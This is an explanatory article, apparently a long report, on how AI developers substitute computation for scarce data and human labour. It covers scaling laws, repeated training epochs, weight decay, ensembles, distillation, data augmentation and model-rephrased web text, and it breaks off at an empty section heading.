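# Substitution of Computation for Data and Human Labour in AI Progress

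## What it means to replace data and labour with computation

Developers build AI systems using computation, data and human labour. They substitute computation for the other two when they spend more on chips and electricity so that they need fewer recorded examples, fewer paid annotators or less of a researcher's time. For example, a robotics team might train a mechanical arm in a simulator instead of recording thousands of real grasps, and a language-model developer that cannot find enough new text might train a model on the same text several times. How fast AI can improve once one of these inputs runs short depends partly on how far such substitution can go.

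### The three inputs

"Compute" usually means the computation used to develop or run AI systems. People measure it in money or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that carry out many such steps in parallel.

Gathered data is what people wrote, recorded, labelled or measured in the world, such as web pages, photographs and sensor readings. Synthetic data comes from a model, a program or a simulator.

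Human labour covers two different jobs. Annotators label examples or judge a system's outputs, and their work becomes part of the dataset. Researchers and engineers design the systems, run the trials and decide what to try next, and their work shapes the method. The two groups differ in size and cost. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, assembled ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images in 20 thousand categories. It also notes that relatively few people are qualified to design a learning system. A technique that reduces the work of one group may do nothing for the other.

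Computer vision had gone through one such exchange by 2012. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers specified by hand the features a program should look for in an image. Neural networks, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI, learn those features from examples. In the annual contest based on ImageNet, no team using the older techniques got its error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet, the contest's first neural network, did so in 2012. Hwang argues that the data alone would not have been enough earlier because chips were too weak: a processor held 37 million transistors in 2000 and 2.3 billion in 2009. Computation therefore replaced part of the researchers' design work, but the change also required a very large amount of work by annotators, and the total need for people did not obviously fall.

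### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, or piece, of a text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of about 0.8 words per token in English. The model contains parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts each next token. A formula then calculates the training loss, which measures how far the predictions were from the real text. The training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then moves on to the next stretch. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, and it uses general text.

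The cost is easy to estimate. Each token costs about 6 FLOP for every parameter, so with N parameters and D tokens a training run takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

FLOP. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model that reads less and a smaller model that reads more. The common rule of thumb, which goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on a model named Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Put D = 20N into the formula and the text a developer needs comes out as

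D = √(20C / 6),

which grows with the square root of compute. Four times the compute calls for twice the text (and twice the parameters).

The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers instead train smaller models on more text than the rule prescribes, because smaller models are cheaper to serve to users. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the ratio used in practice at up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the rule's ratio. This practice increases the demand for text.

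### Why the question arises

Kim and colleagues start by noting that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training roughly quadruples each year.

Both numbers are approximate. The first is based on work by Villalobos and colleagues, who found that the text on an average web page has grown by 2% to 4% a year since 2013. Growth in the number of pages is less certain. One method suggests that Google's index has barely changed in size over a decade, which seems odd because people keep publishing new pages, and other indicators suggest growth nearer 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year for the total amount of text. For compute, the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI, reports growth of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Elsewhere,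 Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

Compute still grows much faster than text even on the figures least favourable to the comparison, 10% a year for text and 4 times a year for compute. Over five years, text grows by a factor of 1.6 and compute by about 1,000, so the square-root rule would require 32 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers increased their datasets by about 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, close to the pace the rule implies. They project that a single training run could use the whole usable stock of public text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

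Paying people to write more would be a very expensive way to enlarge a general training set. According to the same paper, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, roughly the scale of Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their text. The wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for small amounts of specialised writing may well make sense.

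Prices, like scarcity, give developers a reason to replace labour with computation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compiles wages and GPU rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and finds that compute became much cheaper relative to staff. Some of the wage data is guesswork from job postings and salary websites, but the direction is hard to doubt given how far chip prices have fallen relative to performance. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, at least according to its specifications.

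Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in compute, however. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If compute grows by a factor of 5, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, and the rest of the growth comes from higher spending.

The fall in price has also not been steady, and in 2026 it partly reversed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rental prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 40% by the spring. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Some purchase prices rose too. The New Indian Express'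 *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* gives a price of $16,000 for a workstation card that sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, and attributes the rise partly to a shortage of memory chips. Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so it does not include these increases. A decade of falling prices probably outweighs one year of shortage, but a developer who rented chips in 2026 had less reason to replace staff with compute than the long trend would suggest.

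### Hwang's statement of the idea

Tim Hwang argued in 2018, before large language models became the centre of the field, that compute could replace data. Anyone could by then rent computing power as a service, he noted, but collecting and cleaning the right data for a task was still slow and costly, and copyright or privacy law sometimes prohibited it. He identified three lines of research that made it easier to use computation in place of data.

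In simulation, a robot arm learns to grasp by handling virtual objects, and engineers then move the trained controller to a real arm. A developer can run far more virtual trials than a warehouse of real arms would allow, since nothing wears out and nobody has to pick the objects up again. But the simulator has to resemble the real task closely enough, because an arm trained under unrealistic physics will fail on a real table. Hwang expected the method to suit robots better than group behaviour or ecosystems, where nobody understands the underlying forces well enough to program them.

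In self-play, a system generates its own experience by competing against itself. One example is AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without records of human games, which earlier versions had needed. Self-play works only where a contest between two players produces the kind of experience that the task requires. Board games meet this condition, but it is much less clear what the contest would be for a task such as summarising a medical record.

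Hwang used "meta-learning" to mean automating the design of the learning system itself. Researchers had traditionally worked out by hand the architecture of a neural network, meaning how its parts connect. In meta-learning, a program searches for a good architecture, and by 2018 some machine-made designs had beaten human ones on benchmarks. The technique affects data needs indirectly, since a better architecture may reach the same performance with fewer examples. Its effect on labour concerns researchers rather than annotators. Hwang thought it might let computing power substitute "somewhat" for scarce specialists, a deliberate hedge because using it well still took both expertise and a lot of compute. The developer needs compute to run the search and then more to train the design it finds.

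All three change what holds a project back. Where simulation or self-play works, the price of computing replaces the cost of data as the obstacle. A firm can look up the price of computing but often cannot predict the cost of data. Hwang went on to draw conclusions about which firms would gain. His list omits what now seems the simplest substitution, which is using more compute on the data one already has.

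### Measuring substitution

Economists have a standard measure for how easily one input replaces another, the elasticity of substitution, which they write σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Whitfill and Wu apply it to compute and research labour. If a developer picks the cheapest mix that gets a given amount of research done, and σ is constant, then the ratio of compute to labour moves with the relative price raised to the power σ:

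compute / labour ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year each on compute and researchers. Compute then becomes ten times cheaper, while wages and the total budget stay the same. The amount of compute per researcher rises by a factor of 10^σ. Since each unit of compute now costs a tenth as much, the ratio of spending on compute to spending on staff is multiplied by 10^σ / 10.

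| σ | Compute per researcher | Compute's share of spending | Compute bought | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 91% | 18 times as much | 0.18 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 50% | 10 times as much | no change |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 24% | 4.8 times as much | 1.5 times as many |

When σ is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the developer in the top row moves nearly all its money into compute and lets go of four in five researchers. When σ is below 1, they are gross complements, and the same fall in the price of compute leads the developer to hire. It can buy almost five times as much compute and still have money left over, which is best spent on more researchers to use it. The developer in the bottom row still ends up with 3.2 times as much compute per researcher as before, so even complements can replace each other to a limited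 degree.

The difference is larger if the number of researchers is fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with both inputs weighted equally and research output starting at 1, a σ of 0.5 means that output can never exceed 2, however much compute the developer adds. With a σ of 2, output has no upper limit, and four times the original compute would match the original output with no researchers at all. That last result is reason to be a little suspicious of the formula at its extremes. The formula is a reasonable guide for moderate changes, but its results depend heavily on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI research fall on opposite sides of 1.

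Prices are less useful for data because nobody can buy a second web's worth of text. It makes more sense to hold the amount of text fixed and measure how much a model improves as compute increases.

### More compute, substituted compute and better algorithms

A developer can spend more on compute without substituting it for data or labour. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That increase alone is not evidence of substitution. A developer that quadruples its compute, doubles its training text and hires more staff will probably have a better model, but it hasn't replaced any data or labour with compute. Compute and datasets have grown together in this way for much of the recent history of language models.

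Substitution means using more compute so that less of another input is needed. The experiments of Kim and colleagues are a clean example because they limit the training data to 200 million tokens of web text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 10 million parameters. Their default model has 300 million, and one tuned version trains on the text 16 times. With 30 times the parameters and 16 passes, it uses 480 times as much compute as the smaller model would use in one pass over the same text. Without the extra compute, a developer would have needed more text to get any resulting improvement.

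Better algorithms can reduce the need for several inputs at once. Villalobos and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year (with a range of about 1.3 to 6). Some of that comes from using data more efficiently, but they say they do not know how much. The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 each year, so cheaper hardware can explain only a modest part of this. Better algorithms must explain some of the rest, but prices also include the seller's margin, so we can't attribute all of the rest to research.

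We can tell the cases apart by holding performance constant and looking at which inputs rose and which fell. Real methods are often mixtures. When Kim and colleagues added parameters and repeated the text, their models eventually got worse. They then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing large, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and larger models performed better again. The new setting is a better algorithm that takes almost no compute to apply, and it allowed the extra compute to improve performance.

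## Getting more from a fixed dataset by training longer and larger

A developer who has spare compute but no new text can make more passes over the existing text, train a larger model on it, or train several models and average their predictions. All three lower the loss for a while, but with ordinary training methods they eventually stop helping. Much of the research since 2023 has been about postponing that point.

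Researchers judge the result by the loss on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training text but is not used in training. The loss on the training text is a poor guide because a model can lower it just by memorising the text.

### Repeating the text

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Training for many epochs is normal in most of machine learning, but before 2023 most large language models were trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against reusing it. Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, was an exception. Its loss kept falling over 4.25 epochs, but its developers had no comparable model trained on fresh text, so it was hard to tell how much the repetition had helped compared with new text.

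*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) compared training on repeated text with training on new text, using more than 400 training runs. In one pair of runs, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times, while an identical model trained on 178 billion unique tokens once. Both runs used the same compute, and the final loss was only 0.5% higher with the repeated text.

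They then fitted a formula for the value of repeats. It assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before, because the model has already learned part of the information in it. The values of successive passes then form a geometric series, 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² and so on, and a close approximation to the total is

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

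Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of epochs), and R* stands for (1 − δ) / δ. Effective data means the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in a single pass. The fit put R* at about 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. Working the formula through gives these values:

| Epochs | Repeats (R) | Effective data |
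|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 U |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 U |
| 16 | 15 | 10.6 U |
| 40 | 39 | 15.2 U |
| no limit | no limit | 16.4 U |

Training for four epochs on a dataset is nearly as good as training for one epoch on four times as much text. Going from 4 epochs to 40 takes ten times the compute and about quadruples the effective data, and further repetition adds almost nothing.

Muennighoff and colleagues treated model size in the same way, with parameters losing value beyond the number that suits a single pass through the text. In their fit, extra parameters lost value faster than repeats did, with a constant of 5.3 compared with 15.4 for repeats. They therefore advised developers to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters. A larger test with 25 billion unique tokens supported this advice, as a model with 27% fewer parameters than one sized by the Chinchilla law reached a lower loss.

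### When repetition starts to hurt

The loss predicted by the 2023 formula levels off with repeated passes over the data, but in real training runs the loss on held-out text can rise. After enough passes, a large model memorises its training text, including misprints and odd turns of phrase that don't help it predict other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text rises, which is called overfitting.

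Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen. They left most of the affected runs out of their fit because the formula could not represent them, and they expected better regularisation (any technique that discourages memorising) to prevent the problem. Kim and colleagues later saw the same rise with a standard recipe on their 200 million tokens. Even after they tuned the number of epochs, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar rise in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a narrower set of examples.

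Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the formula. They start from the Chinchilla law, in which the loss is the sum of a fixed floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as it reads more tokens. Repeated tokens count in full as tokens read, but they also add a penalty. In its simplest form this is

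penalty = P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the runs. A large model on a small text therefore suffers most. Lovelace and colleagues tested a fuller version of the law by training the models it recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to spend, the 2023 law called for 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. The new law called for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is.)

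The two laws give nearly opposite advice. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, take a position in between, that model size and epochs should grow together. They attribute much of the conflict to what each study holds fixed. If the amount of unique text stays the same, larger models tolerate fewer epochs, and the best number of epochs in their runs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If the text grows along with the model, the best number barely changes.

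There is much less disagreement about the first few repeats. Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. Replaying one portion of the text several times before moving to the next also gave a higher loss than making the same number of passes over the whole text, by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large difference on this scale.

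For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. That takes about 35 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter, and within the range they tested, any further compute makes the model worse. This optimum depends on the training recipe as well as the text. Chai and Xiong kept one recipe throughout, and Muennighoff and colleagues, with other settings, had found that a model of similar size did best after 59 epochs on 100 million tokens.

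### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is an old form of regularisation. At every training step the program shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, so a parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly moves it in the same direction. A pattern that occurs in thousands of passages will keep a parameter large, but a single misprint usually won't. The customary setting of 0.1 goes back to GPT-3 in 2020, which had no comparable shortage of text.

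Kim and colleagues searched over weight decay, the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) together, until no change to any one of them improved the model. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and above, while the best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8. With these settings the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the four sizes they trained fit the curve

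loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the parameters roughly halves the distance to 3.43. By this formula a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so there isn't much left to gain from making a single model bigger.

Lovelace and colleagues found the same effect on a different dataset. When they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P in their penalty fell by about 70%.

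### Ensembles and the limit of a scaling law

Researchers normally compare two training recipes at the same compute. Kim and colleagues instead compare the recipes' limits, such as the 3.43 in the formula above, because they want to know how much a model can learn from a fixed dataset once compute is no longer scarce. Comparing at fixed compute favours the recipe that improves fastest at the start, and the ranking can change as compute increases.

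Ensembles can reach a lower loss. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose scores for each possible next token are averaged. The members differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. With members of 300 million parameters each, the loss approaches 3.34 as the number of members grows, compared with the 3.43 that a single model would approach as its size grows. Three members are enough to beat 3.43. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li, which is that data often contains several features that each support a good prediction. A single model tends to learn only one of these features, while separately trained models tend to learn different ones.

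A large ensemble performs best when each member trains for about twice the usual tuned number of epochs with about half the usual weight decay, so that it overfits more. A researcher tuning one model at fixed compute would have rejected these settings, but the members' errors presumably differ enough for averaging to cancel many of them. The settings lower the loss limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter members to 3.27. Kim and colleagues then let both the size and the number of members grow, and estimate a limit of 3.17, compared with a loss of 3.75 for the best model from the standard recipe. This is a fall in perplexity from about 43 to about 24.

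To express this improvement as saved data, the researchers trained models with the standard recipe on four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to the results. According to the curve, the standard recipe would need a little over a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17, which is 5.17 times the original 200 million.

That number should be treated with some caution because it is the limit of a curve fitted to other limits. Repeating the runs with three random seeds moved the single-model limit by at most 0.02, but this measures only noise, not whether the curve keeps its shape at sizes nobody has trained. Kim and colleagues also give safer figures, from models they trained: 2.09 times less data for the best single model, and 3.75 times less for an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

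### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one of them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, avoids most of this computation. Kim and colleagues used eight models of 300 million parameters to generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

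A single model can also serve as the teacher. In self-distillation, one 300-million-parameter model generated text to train a new model of the same design. The student did better than its teacher and about matched the 3.43 limit, even though the teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the student learns its teacher's features and finds others itself, so the pair works like a small ensemble. Kim and colleagues stress that the training mixture has to include the original text, because other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on model output. Text generated this way and text rephrased by a model are both synthetic data, but self-distillation needs no prompts or rules about what the new text should look like.

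### Smaller datasets in later stages of training

Kim and colleagues also tested repetition and ensembles by continuing to pre-train Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical web text, using only 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens available. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, although 73 divided by 4 is a little over 18.

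Some of the gain came from better settings rather than extra compute. The 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier project. On the 4 billion tokens, those settings gave an average of 30.6%, and a smaller batch size (adjusting the parameters after fewer examples) raised it to 34.5% before any repetition. Repeating the text added 1.3 points, and the ensemble added another 4.8. A run on all 73 billion tokens with better settings might well have scored higher than the ensemble. Stronger weight decay did not help here, possibly because the model had already learned from much other text.

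Repetition can beat new data in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, fine-tuned on long worked solutions. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples improved reasoning more than one pass over a larger set, and the model lost less of its general knowledge. In pre-training, by contrast, repeated text has been at best about as good as new text. A few examples may be enough in fine-tuning because it mostly brings out abilities the model already has, but the comparison does not establish this.

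### The price in compute

Kim and colleagues deliberately set cost aside. It is easy to estimate from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Their 300-million-parameter model reads 3.2 billion tokens over 16 epochs, repeats included, and takes

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (3.2 × 10⁹) = 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The table compares this with one epoch of training for the 10-million-parameter model suited to the same text, and also includes the larger models. All its figures come from simple arithmetic on the training settings, and Kim and colleagues do not report any of them.

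| Training on 200 million tokens | FLOP | Compute compared with the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| 10M parameters, 1 epoch | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 300M parameters, 16 epochs | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 480 times |
| 1.4B parameters, 8 epochs | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,120 times |
| Five models of 1.4B parameters, 16 epochs each | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11,200 times |

The bottom row assumes that the ensemble follows the paper's rule of doubling the epochs. Moving from one 1.4-billion-parameter model to an ensemble of five takes ten times as much compute and raises the data saving from 2.09 times to 3.75 times. Kim and colleagues measure both savings against the best model from the standard recipe, which is also large and trained on repeated text, so the savings would be larger if measured against the 10-million-parameter model. Muennighoff and colleagues had already reported similarly large increases in compute. Their best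 loss on 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times the compute of an efficient single pass.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, a 480-fold increase would take a little under four years and an 11,200-fold increase a little under six. A developer would be very unlikely to use that much more compute if it could buy more text instead. The compute required also rises with the square of the dataset's size, because the model has to grow along with the text. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, 16 epochs over a trillion tokens would require a 1.5-trillion-parameter model and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

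### Masked text and diffusion models

Repeating a passage in training should do less harm if the task changes a little each time, as it does for diffusion language models. In each epoch, the training program hides a new random share of the passage's tokens, and the model predicts them from all the remaining tokens, not only the ones before them. In 2025, two groups reported that diffusion models reached a lower loss than ordinary language models when training text was scarce.

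Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result and showed that most of it came from a weak baseline. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Much stronger weight decay closed this large gap, with losses of 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion model's figures are upper bounds on its true loss, so the ordinary model may not be ahead.

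Masking still helps somewhat when developers add it to ordinary training. Xu and colleagues' masked-input regularization trains the model to predict the next tokens of both a clean passage and a copy with random tokens masked, minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses. This improved on strong weight decay at every model size they tried. The loss fell by only about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters, but from 3.347 to 3.317 for one with 1.4 billion. Each training step needs two passes through the model, so this method too uses extra compute to get more from the same data.

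Xu and colleagues estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They first had to replace the Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for model size and data and so implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. In their runs, extra text helped large models more. Their replacement, SoftQ, lets the two terms interact and better fits both their results and those of Kim and colleagues.

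### The slowrun benchmark

Q Labs has turned the same problem into an open competition called the slowrun, a play on "speedrun" contests to train a model in the shortest time. Entrants receive 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss. One track allows an hour on eight H100 chips, about 100 times the compute of a one-epoch baseline, and another places almost no limit on hardware or time. The organisers' starting entry trains in about 47 minutes and costs roughly $12.

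In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. It reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched the performance a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach. Kim and colleagues measured a 3.75-fold gain, but they used a different baseline, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Slowrun is also a competition, and entrants who keep adjusting their methods against the same held-out text may partly be fitting the methods to that text.

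On a small budget, it is still hard to do better than simply repeating the data. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) also used 100 million tokens, and found that at equal compute, repeated passes gave a lower loss than using part of the budget to train on artificial sequences first.

### Results at larger scale

Of the approaches in this section, modest repetition is supported by evidence at the largest scale. The comparison of four epochs with one used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion training tokens, which is small compared with today's largest models but still substantial.

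Support for the other methods comes from much smaller datasets. Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on at most 1.6 billion tokens, and Xu and colleagues on at most 400 million. A trillion tokens is more than 600 times the larger of these. To argue that the savings persist, Kim and colleagues compare how the standard recipe, the regularised recipe and the ensembles improve with more text. The three curves fall at almost the same rate (with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24) towards similar floors (1.89 to 1.96), which would mean that the methods save the same proportion of data at every size. But Kim and colleagues call the curves noisy. Each has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four points, so a small error in the exponent could greatly change the savings predicted for a dataset 600 times larger.

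Gains may also be smaller at the frontier because some developers train on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, and a model that small relative to its training text has much less capacity to memorise it. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that such a model could be trained on the same text more times without harm, though they tested only up to 300 tokens per parameter. Strong weight decay would then have less overfitting to prevent. Distillation might still help, because it gives one small model the benefit of many, but none of these studies tested it on trillions of tokens.

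For some languages, the datasets in these experiments are already realistic in size. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering a large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. The five-model ensemble in the table above would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventieth of the compute Muennighoff and colleagues used for their 25-billion-token test. A developer would still have to check that methods tested mainly on English work in Basque, but the check would take relatively little compute.

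## Making new training data from old data and from models

A model trained too many times on the same examples starts to memorise them. Developers can delay this by changing the examples between passes, or they can use a program or another model to generate new ones. Both methods use compute instead of gathering more data, though much of what makes the new examples useful comes from people or earlier models.

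### Altered copies of images

Data augmentation means making altered copies of existing examples so that one collected example serves as several. AlexNet's developers relied on it in 2012. They cut 224 by 224 pixel squares from random positions in 256 by 256 pixel images and mirrored some of them, which gave 2,048 possible versions of each image. These versions overlap so much that they are far less useful for training than 2,048 separate photographs, but the developers reported that their network overfitted badly without them.

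The altered copies add an engineer's knowledge of which changes leave the right answer the same. A mirrored cat is still a cat, so a network can learn to ignore left and right without more photographs. But mirroring a letter b turns it into a d, and mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, so the engineer has to know the task well enough to choose the changes.

In 2018, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues at Google automated part of this choice with a search program called AutoAugment. The program proposes a policy, which is a list of operations such as rotating an image or shifting its colours, each with a probability and a strength. It trains a small network under that policy, measures the network's accuracy on labelled images held back from training, and uses the score to propose a better policy. The search took around 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small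 images. People still wrote the list of possible operations, but the program used the held-back labels to learn which changes were safe. Cubuk and colleagues later found that choosing operations at random, with only two settings to tune, worked about as well, so most of the search computation had been unnecessary.

### Rephrasing web pages

Few mechanical changes of this kind work on text, since deleting a "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A language model can change the wording much more and still keep the meaning. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite passages from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and difficult, and question-and-answer. They kept passages to 300 tokens because the model tended to drop information from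 longer ones. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that the training data still included the typing errors and untidy formatting of real web pages.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rewritten versions averaged 49.4% on eight general benchmarks. The same model trained on 170 billion tokens of C4 alone averaged 47.3%. Maini and colleagues reported that rephrasing made training about three times faster. They also trained models on text altered mechanically, by replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random. These models predicted other kinds of text much less well than models trained on rephrased pages.

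Rephrased text works best as a supplement to web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures. Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web text alone. But when the dataset was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10 times fewer training tokens. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Kang and colleagues also tested "textbooks" that a model wrote from keywords, without a source page. Training on these alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and mixing in a one-third share helped only after about 20 billion tokens.

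The comparison was with an unfiltered web crawl. Rewriting messy pages in clean English has some of the same effect as filtering, so the gain over carefully filtered text would probably be smaller. The gain is also measured in tokens trained on rather than pages gathered, since every rephrased document needs an original.

*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) gets closer to measuring how much data is saved. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, but the experiments are informative. In most of them, DatologyAI trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of which were good web text. The table shows how the average score on 14 benchmarks depended on what the other half contained.

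| The other 10 billion tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same kind | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| A model's summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model | 47.1% |
| Rephrased low-quality web text | 48.6% |
| Rephrased versions of the same good web text | 49.2% |
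| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rephrasing 10 billion tokens of good text therefore raised the score more than gathering another 10 billion. Part of the gain presumably comes from format. The benchmarks consist of questions, and many rephrasing prompts turn pages into questions and answers, whereas only about 2.7% of a sample of web text was conversational. But scores improved only modestly when DatologyAI raised the share of natural conversation in the training text, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

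*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used rephrased text to train a very large model. A language model rewrites long documents one piece at a time with the surrounding context in view. A program then joins the pieces and checks that their meaning matches the source. The developers tested the method on an early version of Kimi K2 using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten training passes over the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8%, ten passes over a single rephrased version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten rephrased versions gave 28.9%. Most of the gain came from rephrasing the text once, and the rest came from having ten versions. When the developers applied the method to other large collections, they rephrased each at most twice.

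### The cost of rephrasing

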